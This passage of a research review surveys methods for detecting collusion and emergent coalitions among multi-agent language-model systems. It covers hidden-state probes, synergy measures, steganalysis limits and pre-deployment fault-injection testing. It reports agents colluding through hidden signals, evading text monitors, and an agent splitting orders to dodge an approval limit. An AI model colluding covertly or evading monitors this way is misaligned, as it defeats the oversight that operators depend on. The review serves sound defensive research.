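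| What the text described | What the cut separated | R |
|---|---|---|
| Two named teams | The teams, 5 of 5 times | 1.086 |
| One team of four | Nothing consistent | 1.004 |
| Two pairs working together, no team names | The pairs, 5 of 5 | 1.075 |
| All four working together, no team names | Nothing consistent | 1.009 |
| Team names that matched who worked together | The named teams, 5 of 5 | 1.16 |
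| Team names that contradicted who worked together | The named teams, 5 of 5 | 1.15 |
| Alice working with Carol, the others alone, no team names | Alice and Carol from Bob and Dave, 5 of 5 | 1.19 |

When the text announced that two people had changed teams, the cut matched the new teams in all five repeats. In the last three tests, the total mutual information among the four names was nearly the same (3.59, 3.49 and 3.81), so the total would not have revealed who was on the same team.

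The splits are consistent, but the differences behind them are small. With two pairs, an R of 1.086 corresponds to a Φ of about 0.65, compared with 0.667 for a uniform graph and 0.333 in the worked example. Also, one side of a cut isn't necessarily a coalition. In the last test, Bob and Dave worked alone, and the method grouped them only because it has to put every agent on one side or the other.

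Team names overrode the description of who actually worked with whom. Designers often name teams in their agents' prompts, so a monitor might report the planned structure and miss the actual one. Berg and colleagues suggest removing such labels, or controlling for them, before measuring.

The effect may have a simpler explanation. Qwen3-0.6B processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at a name can't reflect anything that comes later. If the team names came first and the researchers recorded the hidden state at each person's first mention, that state couldn't reflect who worked with whom. Reversing the order of the two descriptions, or recording at the last mention of each name, would show whether this explains the effect.

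Word order could also affect the other tests. In the paper's examples, teammates usually appear in the same sentence and the other team in a different one. The researchers varied which team came first, but teammates still appeared together. A text that introduced Alice, Carol, Bob and Dave in four separate sentences, each naming that agent's team, would show whether the model had represented the teams or only which names shared a sentence.

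Even if the results survive these checks, they concern how one model represents a described group. All four names are in the same text, and they don't stand for separate agents that act, choose or send messages. Berg and colleagues accept this limitation and call the test a bridge to real groups. The next step would be to use language models that interact. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, where they look for a counterpart to the synchrony between the brains of people who interact.

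### Looking for collusion directly

Other researchers have examined the internal states of language-model agents that do talk to each other. They use a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise a property in a model's hidden states. Unlike a graph of mutual information, a probe needs examples of collusion, but it is meant to detect collusion itself rather than just a tie between agents.

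*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) puts a probe on each agent and combines the scores. The colluding agents, if there are any, aren't known in advance, and even five agents can form 26 different subgroups of two or more. One of the paper's methods looks for the subgroup that best explains the scores, and another averages over all the subgroups. No way of combining the scores was best on every task.

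The researchers trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then tested them on blackjack games in which colluding agents passed information about the cards through hidden signals. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method for each of the four models scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack games. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples from the committee task, caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

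The probes transferred only partly to collusion that no one had asked for. Rose and colleagues tested them in other researchers' environments where collusion had emerged without instruction, including one in which agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Instructed collusion may therefore be a poor model for the kind that emerges.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, offer a likely reason. In the earlier tests, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction but refused it, because an added sentence in their prompts said they had decided not to go along.

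| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, probe made by the published method | 0.46 |
| Colluders and refusers, probe that had learned from both | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction and refusal note removed | 0.61 |
| Agents with one prompt that chose freely, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into the model, no instruction | 0.995 |

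The published method couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers at all. The better probe's score fell from 1.00 to 0.61, which shows that it was mostly detecting the refusal note. The instruction is the same kind of confound as the shared target in the planted groups, because in both cases an input that should have been controlled varied with what the researchers wanted to detect.

The free-choice result is the best evidence that hidden states contain information about the decision itself, since all of those agents had received the same instruction. Removing the instruction also makes the inputs differ from the probe's training data, so 0.73 may understate what the hidden states contain. The 0.995 is harder to interpret. The probes were not trained on agents with a trained-in goal, yet they identified these agents even from messages written before any of them had argued for the goal in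 public. But Mohsin and Rahman note that the probes may have detected some other trace of the agents' training.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.73 isn't yet a practical monitor. The probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts to collude when its threshold was set to flag 1% of honest groups. If 100 of 10,000 groups colluded, it would flag 45 colluding groups and 99 honest ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

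The timing of a test can also inflate its results. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that used only the votes scored 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. A test run after the group has acted may only detect the outcome, and the same could happen with a graph of hidden states recorded after the agents have all seen the same result.

### Using the graph as a screen

Berg and colleagues present their method as a screening tool that flags possible coalitions for closer inspection, "rather than as a standalone detector of collusion or intent". This describes its purpose fairly, but they haven't yet shown that it works as a screen for language-model agents. To show that, they would need to measure how many real coalitions it finds and how many false alarms it raises among agents that share a model, a prompt and a task.

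The screen can also miss a coalition because it examines agents two at a time. Suppose A and B each hold a random bit, and C holds 1 if their bits differ and 0 if they match. Any two agents together can work out the third's bit, but the mutual information between every pair is 0. Agents that divided a secret this way would have no edges between them. Sampling single neurons creates the same problem inside an agent, since a pattern spread over many neurons may not show up in any one of them.

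When the screen flags a group, it can't show who leads it, because mutual information is symmetric. If A and B seem to follow E, a tester could change only what E sends and see whether the hidden states of A and B change. Repeating this with A and B would show whether they also influence E. Bailey and Schneider likewise call for tests that intervene in the system, because Φ might respond only to redundancy.

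A real deployment may not supply the data that the screen needs. Berg and colleagues had 150 or 200 comparable observations of every agent, but a swarm that works on one long project runs only once. A tester could treat successive stretches of time as observations, as Bailey and Schneider did with the oscillators, but the ties may change over that time. Restarting copies of the swarm from a saved point would give better data but take much more computation. The 1,200 agents on the main OpenAI board would form 719,400 pairs, and each extra run would have to record every agent's hidden states.

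Both the graph and the probes require access to the agents' internal states. A developer can record these states for its own models, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model. A company that rents a model over the internet usually receives only the model's output, so it would need the developer's help, or help from every developer involved if its agents run on models from several. Without that help, testers have to work from the agents' behaviour and messages.

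## Finding coalitions from behaviour and messages alone

An observer who can't record agents' hidden states can still record their actions and test whether those actions fit together better than the actions of separate agents would. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; revised version at ICLR 2026) developed such a test for agents that never exchange messages.

### A guessing game without messages

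Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum of their guesses has to equal a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing.

Riedl gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the sum is 50, which is too low, and if they all guess 6, it is 60, which is too high. Identical agents can go back and forth between the two indefinitely. They would succeed if five guessed 5 and the other five guessed 6, but they have no way to arrange this.

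Riedl compared three prompts, each with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The plain prompt explains the game and advises agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gives each agent a name, a job and a personality. The theory-of-mind prompt adds a request to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them. Complementary behaviour under this last prompt is therefore partly a result of the instructions, although the prompt doesn't tell any agent which role to take.

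### What two agents predict together

Time-delayed mutual information measures how much the agents' present behaviour reduces uncertainty about their later behaviour. Riedl labels each guess as high or low and calculates how well two agents' labels in one round predict the pair's labels in the next. This information has four parts:

total = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Only one of the agents provides unique information, while either agent alone provides redundant information. Synergistic information is available only from the two together.

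The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, the rule that set C's bit in the earlier example of a divided secret (1 if A's and B's random bits differ, 0 if they match). Neither bit alone provides any information about the outcome, but together they determine it, providing 1 bit of information, all of it synergistic. If A and B always held the same random bit and the outcome copied it, either agent would provide the full 1 bit of information, all of it redundant.

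Mutual information gives only three numbers here (for A, for B and for both together), too few to determine four parts. Riedl therefore needs a separate definition of redundancy, which compares how much information each agent provides about each possible outcome and takes the smaller amount.

This definition can find synergy between unconnected agents. Suppose that in each run, A and B each start with a random one-bit label and then repeat it. Each label provides 1 bit about the pair's next state, and together they provide 2. Because each provides 1 bit, the definition counts 1 bit as redundant, even though A's label predicts only A and B's predicts only B. That leaves no unique information, so the other bit counts as synergy. Whether this causes a false alarm depends on the baseline.

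### Two shuffled baselines

To build a shuffled baseline, the tester randomly rearranges the real data many times to destroy one kind of order, recalculating the score each time. A real score well above the shuffled ones suggests that this kind of order matters.

Riedl's identity shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total the same but leaves no agent with a steady role. This tests whether it matters which agent made which guess. The shuffle would also break up the steady habits of the two unconnected agents above, so the test could wrongly label them as coordinated.

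The timing shuffle is harder to interpret because Riedl describes it in two different ways. In the main text, it keeps each agent's own pattern over time but breaks the alignment between agents, so the two unconnected agents would score about the same before and after shuffling, as they should. In the appendix, it moves short blocks of rounds for all the agents at once. This keeps the agents aligned within each round but breaks up each agent's own longer pattern, so separate habits could still produce a high score.

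Riedl tries to rule out such habits by removing each agent's trend over the game before shuffling. All ten agents receive the same feedback, so another check subtracts the behaviour of a simulated agent that follows the feedback mechanically.

### Results by prompt and model

Groups found the target about equally often under all three prompts, but they differed in how the agents' guesses were related. In the table, p is the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance.

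| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| The group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
| Three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p < 0.001 |

About 5% of groups would be significant by chance, so the shares in the first row are high. But the theory-of-mind groups, which Riedl considers the most coordinated, have the lowest share. The evidence that they are coordinated comes from the last row. Even there, a third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair already predicted, and Riedl concludes that the agents had aligned with the group's feedback instead of forming ties with particular partners.

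The result in the second row depends on combining many groups. Only 3.5% of groups were significant individually, fewer than chance would produce. A company with one deployment to examine can't pool weak evidence the way a researcher with 600 games can.

The results also depend on the baseline. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed trends, the plain and persona groups showed synergy between pairs and the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.99). When Riedl subtracted the mechanical agent instead, only the theory-of-mind groups showed it (p = 0.025). Riedl attributes the conflict to sparse data. This is plausible because three levels create 81 possible combinations of two agents' present and next labels, but each game provides at most 19 steps from one round to the next. That figure assumes the limit of 20 rounds per game given in an explainer of the study's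 first version, also titled *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Each cell shows the share of groups that found the target, followed by the share whose agents differed consistently from one another.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 86% | 14% / 92% | 5.5% / 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 68% | 59% / 77% | 61% / 86% |
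| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 64% | 75% / 77% | 71% / 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% / 89% | 71% / 94% | 58% / 97% |

Agents can take on distinct roles without coordinating usefully. With the smallest model, agents differed from one another in at least 80% of groups, but the groups nearly always failed. With GPT-4.1, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better.

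After Riedl removed trends, synergy between pairs was significant only under the persona prompt for the two Llama models, only under the other two prompts for Gemini, and under all three for Qwen3. The Qwen3 result needs particular caution because those agents tended to reason in endless loops, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. Separate habits of this kind can show up as synergy in the measure.

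### A shuffle that could give only one answer

A badly built baseline can make any group look coordinated. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) analysed the public logs of the German wiki that OpenAI agents had used as a message board. Murtuza planned to count how many pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours came from two different agents, and compare this with the count after shuffling the agents' names.

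In the first attempt, the program discarded pairs by the same agent before it counted pairs by different agents. The count therefore included all 2,286,667 remaining pairs, and shuffling could only lower it. The result looked highly significant (p = 0.0005) but would have looked that way whatever the agents had done. Murtuza noticed the error because the count equalled the total number of pairs.

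The corrected test gave the opposite result. Of 27,162 pairs, 88.6% came from different agents, a significantly smaller share than after shuffling. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page. The result isn't evidence against coordination, because the shuffle broke up ordinary working sessions by scattering each agent's edits. Almost any log of real work would give a similar result. Moving whole sessions would give a fairer baseline.

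A few busy pages can also dominate the results of a test like this. Murtuza had left out eight pages that nearly every agent visited, including one that was probably the wiki's front page. Putting them back raised the number of pairs to 556,513 and the share from different agents to 95.2%. Agents that all visit the front page will often edit it soon after one another, whether or not they are working together.

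The text of the messages was better evidence. Murtuza classified 4,320 edits, 32% of the total, as communication between agents. An initial search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33, and Murtuza identified the words the agents used by reading a sample of their edits. A monitor with a fixed word list could therefore have missed more than 99% of this communication.

### Agents from different organisations

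The wiki agents appear to have come from one company, which could in principle have examined their internal states. On a procurement platform, by contrast, the bidding agents may belong to competing firms that won't let the platform's operator inspect their models. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for this situation. It uses only the agents' messages, their tool calls and the timing of both, and it may have these records for only some of the agents. It combines five kinds of evidence:

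- how much an agent's output reveals about the outcome over many runs, such as which firm wins a contract
- whether shuffling the agents' identities changes the relationship between output and outcome
- how far the wording departs from ordinary messages in the same context
- the timing and frequency of messages and actions
- the order and content of tool calls

The first two need a more careful baseline than Ghanem's. Ghanem expects an honest group's output to reveal almost nothing about the outcome, but a low bid predicts the winner even in an honest auction. Identities matter there too, because a supplier with lower costs will win more often than its rivals. The baseline has to account for prices and costs before any remaining link counts as evidence of collusion.

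The detector's threshold comes from groups known to be honest. To keep false alarms at 1%, for example, it flags only groups that score higher than 99% of the honest ones. This works if the honest groups resemble those the detector is later used on. Mohsin and Rahman set thresholds for their own monitor in a similar way and found that the promised false-alarm rate no longer held when the agents' prompts were worded differently.

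Nobody yet knows the error rates of Ghanem's detector. The paper includes tables of error rates, but Ghanem labels the numbers as illustrative placeholders that must be replaced with measured results.

### When detection must fail

Ghanem's argument that detection has a limit is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on those missing measurements. Any detector divides all possible records of a group's behaviour into those it flags and those it doesn't. Let δ be the largest amount by which colluding groups can be more likely than honest ones to produce a record in any such flagged set. If a detector flags 1% of honest groups, it can flag at most 1% + δ of colluding groups. A standard inequality then gives

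detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + δ ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

where ε is the relative entropy, a measure of how far colluding behaviour departs statistically from honest behaviour. If ε is 0.005, then √(ε/2) is 0.05, and a detector with 1% false alarms can catch at most 6% of colluding groups.

Agents that pass more hidden information generally have to depart further from ordinary behaviour, which raises ε. Ghanem concludes that below some rate of hidden communication, no detector relying on the outward record can do meaningfully better than chance. Colluders may need to pass very little information, since naming the winner of each auction takes only a few bits.

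The ceiling is valid, but ε describes the whole record and adds up over independent rounds, so there is no fixed rate below which colluders are safe. If each round contributes 0.005, then 100 rounds contribute 0.5, and the ceiling rises from 6% to 51%. An observer who received only half of those messages would have a ceiling of about 36%, provided the messages were independent. Observing more rounds therefore helps unless the colluders' behaviour is statistically identical to that of honest agents. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a good detector, though, because the observer still has to know what honest behaviour looks like.

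The limit also assumes an observer who only watches. Ghanem suggests that a monitor might learn more by intervening, for example by slowing some agents down and recording how the others respond.

Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that some agents can find partners through ordinary public discussion, often without monitors noticing. In Mohsin and Rahman's committee discussions, four monitors that read only text caught between 10% and 25% of attempts to collude before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had argued in public for the outcome the colluders wanted. A program that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts. The same program caught 36% when the task was to review computer code, so how much colluders reveal in public depends on the task.

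### Synergy, a shared signal or a list of members

Riedl's measures indicate whether a group's behaviour has a joint structure, but they don't identify a coalition within the group. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and Riedl takes the median score over all of them. A coalition of three would account for only three pairs, so it would hardly move the median. A designer may also want synergy, since agents that split a job sensibly should complement one another.

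Ghanem's detector looks for a shared signal, meaning a link between agents' actions and an outcome that some of them have agreed on privately. If it worked, it would be closer to a test for collusion than Riedl's measures. It would still need to rule out a public signal, such as a price list that every bidder reads. It gives a score for the whole population, so the operator would have to work out which agents belong to the coalition.

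Mohsin and Rahman describe a way to produce a list of members. It starts with a suspicion score for each agent, which can come from a text monitor, and compares every possible subgroup with the remaining agents:

S = (average score inside − average score outside) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k))

Here k is the size of the subgroup and n is the total number of agents. Suppose five agents have scores of 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. The two highest-scoring agents give an S of 3.3, compared with 2.0 for one of them and 2.2 for the top three, so the method selects the pair. For each subgroup size, the highest-scoring agents give the largest S, so with five agents the method only has to check four subgroups, one for each size, instead of all 30.

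The list matched the real colluders perfectly when the scores came from hidden states, but mostly because those states revealed which agents had been told to collude. Scores based on text would give a less reliable list. The method also doesn't measure ties between agents, so two agents that were each deceiving the group independently would both score high and be listed as a coalition.

Another approach is to measure the damage. *Colosseum* compares the collusion that agents' prompts call for with the collusion in their actions. It defines collusion as unprompted if it appears in the agents' behaviour but the prompts don't call for it. If the prompts call for collusion but the behaviour shows almost none, the collusion exists only on paper. Like the collusion index for sellers, this approach can find harm without decoding any message. It works less well if colluders cause little visible damage,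 and it needs a good estimate of what honest agents of the same ability would have achieved.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with low error rates can be wrong about most of the groups it flags if collusion is rare. Suppose 1% of groups collude, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest groups. Among 10,000 groups, 100 collude, and the detector flags 90 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest groups, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged groups are colluding.

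In general, if a share p of groups collude, and the detector has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of flagged groups that are colluding is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Flagged groups that are colluding |
|---|---|
| 1% collude, 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 15% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 17% |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 48% |
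| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 90% |
| 20% of groups collude | 82% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few colluding groups. Mohsin and Rahman's text monitors caught 10% to 25% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, so only 9% to 20% of the groups they flagged would be colluding. But very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. Their largest set without collusion had 3,894 groups, so a 0.1% rate meant about four false alarms.

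Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate checked the same honest group 20 times, and its errors were independent, it would have a 64% chance of flagging that group at least once. An operator who plans to check a group every day should set the threshold to limit false alarms over the whole period, not just in each check.

A test whose alarms are usually wrong can still help decide where to look. Inspecting the 585 flagged groups would find 90 of the 100 that collude, whereas inspecting the same number at random would find about six. Counting only groups that a second test with the same error rates also flags would raise the share of correct alarms from 15% to 77%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Two tests that both react to agents sharing a model or a prompt would tend to flag the same honest groups.

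## Testing a group of agents before deployment

Before deployment, a tester can run the same group of agents many times, cut communication channels between them, replace members and feed them errors. Once the group is deployed, an observer is mostly limited to the record of what it happens to do.

### What each kind of test can find

The agent time a test takes grows with the number of agents, the length of each run and the number of runs. Sixty runs of one simulated day with a single agent take 60 agent-days, while sixty runs of a month of 20 working days with twelve agents take 14,400. The table lists the main tests roughly in order of agent time, from least to most.

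| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of shared resources | Possible channels | Whether agents will use them |
| Single-agent tests | Habits and blind spots that all copies share | Structure that takes several agents to form |
| Short runs of a small group | Hubs and agreements that form quickly | Structure that needs more agents or more time |
| Runs with a channel cut or partners reshuffled | Whether a pattern depends on that channel or those partners | Ties that use another route |
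| Removing or corrupting one agent, injecting faults | Bottlenecks and the spread of errors | Coalitions that don't affect the measured result |
| Sweeps of group size and duration | Structure that appears only in larger or longer-running groups | Anything beyond the largest size tested |
| Long simulated worlds | Slow drift, factions, invented rules | How often these occur, because few people can afford many runs |
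| Pilots | The effect of real data and real people | Failures that the extra supervision prevents |

A tester can audit the possible channels between agents without running the agents. For every file, queue, database and public listing, the tester checks which agents can write to it and which can read it. Any place where one agent can write and another can read is a possible channel, as in OpenAI's package store. The tester can confirm a suspected channel by writing a harmless, unique string from one agent's account and searching for it from the others.

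A tester can learn something about a group from a single agent by inventing the other members. Reid and colleagues suggest asking an agent factual questions alongside made-up answers from its peers, and counting how often it abandons a correct answer. They also suggest giving every agent in a fraud-detection group the same unfamiliar frauds, to see whether they miss the same ones. If five agents each miss 10% of frauds and their errors are independent, only one fraud in 100,000 will get past all five. But if they all miss the same frauds, the group will still miss 10%, and the four extra agents add no protection.

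Reshuffling partners, as with the paired reviewers, helps show whether an agent favors a particular partner or behaves the same way with any partner. Testing across a range of group sizes and numbers of rounds takes many runs, but it is hard to avoid because the convention a group settles on can change with its size, and mutual approval among reviewers took several rounds to develop.

### Comparing the plan with the log

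Drawing the planned graph takes some digging. *FLARE* (2026), which presents an automatic testing method for multi-agent software, points out that developers usually scatter their agents' definitions over prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files. Once a tester has collected these, the comparison could go as follows:

1. Draw a node for every agent and every shared resource, with an arrow for each message, instruction, read or write that the designers intended.
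2. Add a dotted arrow for everything else that the permissions allow.
3. Run the group and log who sent, opened or changed what, and when. Draw an arrow from A to B in the actual graph only if B received or opened something that A produced.
4. List the actual arrows that the plan lacks and the planned arrows that no agent used. A reviewer that never opens the supporting documents isn't reviewing.
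5. Calculate each node's betweenness and share of the traffic in both graphs, and flag any node that has become much more central than planned.
6. Perturb each flagged node or arrow, and measure what changes.

The tester should compare the graphs one run at a time. If the agents are similar, a different one may become the hub in each run, and a graph averaged over many runs would then show them all as equally central.

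*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that logs matching traces of an ordinary run and a run with faults. It doesn't yet compare the traces automatically, so the user has to do that. Many testers will use a language model to classify messages by purpose, such as giving an order or sharing a fact. Reid and colleagues recommend checking these classifications against human labels, and repeating the check whenever the task, the network or the underlying model changes.

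### Finding a hub by removing agents

The most direct test for a hub is to run the group with all agents present, then with each agent removed in turn. With n agents and r runs of each version, this takes r(n + 1) runs, or 390 for twelve agents and 30 runs per version. An agent's importance is the average result for the full group minus the average result without that agent.

Removing any useful agent will lower the group's performance somewhat, because the group loses that agent's work. The tester can find out whether the group depends on the agent's role or on the position it has acquired by replacing it with a fresh copy that has the same role and no memory. If the group recovers, it needed the role, which the designers already knew about. If it doesn't, the group relied on something the old agent had built up, such as knowledge or the other agents' trust.

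Removing agents from the start works badly when the hub varies between runs. Suppose a hub forms in one run in three and is equally likely to be any of twelve agents. Removing agent 4 then removes the future hub in only one run in 36, and another agent may take its place. Testers can get better results by saving each run partway through, using the log to find the likely hub, and restarting from the saved point with and without that agent. They need the unchanged restart as a baseline because language-model agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice.

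If two agents can do each other's work, removing either one alone may not lower the group's performance, so the tester also needs to remove both together. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, so a tester might remove only the pairs that look interchangeable in the log. The tester should also test a suspected hub both by removing it and by corrupting its output. People will notice if a missing hub stops the work, but a hub that passes on a wrong number can mislead the whole group while the work continues.

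### Injecting faults on purpose

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 types of fault and injects them into a group of agents in three ways: by changing prompts, by altering an agent's output before it reaches the recipient, and by duplicating or misdirecting messages. To score robustness, it takes the tasks the group solved without a fault and measures the share it still solves with one.

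The tests covered three systems, each running on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of steps. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends faulty answers back. In Camel, two agents shop on a simulated website. MetaGPT scored above 93% when messages were duplicated or misdirected, because its software filters out such messages. Its score fell to zero when a prompt told agents to trust another agent unconditionally.

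Given the same instruction to trust, Table-Critic scored 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly. GPT-5 did better on faults that required reasoning. When the researchers inserted false facts into MetaGPT's messages, the system scored 45.3% with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3.

The scores lack a reliable baseline because the researchers ran each task only once without an injected fault. A group that solves a task half the time will fail about half its reruns even with no fault injected. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 37.8% of its tasks with GPT-5. The researchers also credit Table-Critic's resilience to its loop of criticism and correction, but the three systems did different tasks, which could also explain the difference. Some of the injected faults are debatable too. One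 is an instruction to take 10% off orders over $100, with a maximum discount of $5. In the paper's illustration, the researchers count code that applies the $5 cap as failing to spot a contradiction, although that code satisfies both conditions.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of structure because it compares three structures on matched tasks, in more than 29,000 runs altogether. When messages between agents were delayed, dropped or corrupted, flat groups still completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for groups that worked in sequence and 3.2% for hierarchies.

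Nearly all of this difference arose when a fault hit the message that carries evidence to the agent that verifies the result or makes the decision. When that message failed to arrive, flat groups succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others. When a fault hit an earlier request or observation, the structures differed by less than one point. The evidence message was therefore a bottleneck, and flat groups did better mainly because the verifier could get the evidence by another route. Adding a second route to the verifier in a hierarchy might have the same effect.

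About a fifth of the failures produced no immediate warning. When only part of a message was missing, the share rose to 76%, because the rest still looked like a valid message. A monitor that relies on error reports would miss most of these partial-message failures.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) found that hierarchical groups were the most resilient, which appears to contradict these results. Their performance fell by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. But that study introduced mistakes into agents' answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues disrupted message delivery. An agent higher up can catch a subordinate's mistake but may be unable to recover a message that never arrives. A tester should therefore inject both kinds of fault before concluding that a structure is robust.

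Testers can also use injected faults to check the monitors, because they know where each error began. *Aegis*, a dataset presented in 2026, contains 9,533 records of agents working in groups, each labelled with the agent at fault. A program made the records by inserting errors into successful runs. A monitor that can't identify the faulty agent in records like these is unlikely to do so in a real failure, where the cause may be less clear.

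### How many runs are enough

If a structure forms in a share p of runs, the probability that it appears in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a structure that forms in one run in three, that probability is 0.30 with three runs and 0.017 with ten. HiddenBench groups formed hubs at about this rate, so seeing no hub in three runs would be weak evidence that such a group doesn't form them.

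If a behavior doesn't appear in any of n test runs, the usual upper limit on its rate is the value p at which n clean runs would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is about 5% after 60 clean runs and about 1% after 300.

These formulas assume that the runs are independent, but OpenAI's supposedly separate agents were not independent. Each run of a group also counts as only one observation, even if the group has a hundred agents.

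Comparing two versions of a group takes more runs than checking whether a behavior ever occurs. Suppose a hub forms in 30% of runs with a shared file and 10% of runs without it. A tester would then need about 62 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks and saved starting points for both versions can reduce that number.

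Repetition alone quickly becomes impractical when a coalition or bottleneck is rare. To show that it appears in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 3,000 runs in which it never appears. Reid and colleagues recommend creating the conditions that might cause rare failures. The tester then has to multiply the failure rate under those conditions by how often the conditions arise. If a group fails in 20% of months with a corrupted price list, and one month in 100 has such a list, this cause will produce a failure in 0.2% of months.

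Because simulations also differ from deployments, Reid and colleagues propose multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. After a clean test, the observed rate is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper limit on the failure rate. With 60 clean runs, a factor of 2 would raise that limit from 5% to 10%. The choice of factor is a judgement, and only comparisons between earlier simulations and deployments could provide better evidence for it.

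### A worked example with twelve purchasing agents

Suppose a hotel chain wants twelve agents to buy its supplies. Each of six request agents serves one hotel and sends orders to one of three buyers. A budget agent tracks spending, a records agent provides information about suppliers, and a reviewer must read two quotes before approving any order of $10,000 or more. The buyers are supposed to choose suppliers independently.

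The planned graph has 16 links: six between request agents and buyers, three between buyers and the budget agent, three between buyers and the reviewer, and four from the records agent to the buyers and reviewer. An audit finds that all twelve agents can read and write comments in the supplier database. This gives the other 50 pairs a possible channel. The tester leaves it open to see what the agents do with it, and writes down the pass criteria before the first run:

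| Check | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Unplanned channels | The designers have closed or started logging every one |
| Unplanned hub | None in 60 ordinary runs |
| Large orders approved without two quotes | None in the same 60 runs |
| Orders split to avoid review | No cluster of orders that follows the review limit when it moves |
| Tenfold error in one request | A person sees the order before it goes out, in all of 60 runs |
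| One lost message between linked agents | The group raises an alarm within a simulated day, in all of 60 runs |

Each run simulates a month. The tester counts a buyer as an unplanned hub if hiding its comments changes the other buyers' choices of supplier by at least 20 percentage points more than restarting the run with nothing changed does.

In 20 of the 60 ordinary runs, two buyers begin to choose whichever supplier the third has praised. The tester restarts each of these runs from the tenth day. When nothing is changed, 8% of the two buyers' orders go to a different supplier than in the original run, compared with 45% when the comments are hidden. The difference is 37 points, so the group fails. No single order looks wrong, and someone reviewing one buyer's transcript would see an agent sensibly consulting the database. But one false comment about a discount could now send all three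 buyers to an expensive supplier.

The check for split orders is based on a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, in which one agent is judged on keeping stock available and another on cash flow. The first agent avoids an approval limit by placing orders of $9,999, and the company loses its bulk discounts. In the hotel test, 6% of orders fall between $9,000 and $9,999, which looks suspicious. The tester raises the review limit to $15,000. The share stays at 6% and no new cluster appears below $15,000, so the orders are probably that size because of what the hotels need, and the group passes this check.

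For the tenfold error, the tester has a request agent ask for 5,000 towels instead of 500. The reviewer refers the order to a person in 57 runs but approves it in three, so the group fails again. Reid and colleagues recommend recording how much money such an error costs by the time it has spread, and how long a human manager takes to trace it to its source. These figures help the company judge how serious a failure is and whether people could correct it in time.

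The designers then hide comments from each buyer until it has chosen a supplier, and add a simple program that stops any order far above the hotel's usual quantity. The tester repeats all the checks, since either change could create a new coalition or bottleneck. If no hub appears in the new set of 60 runs, hubs probably form in less than 5% of runs.

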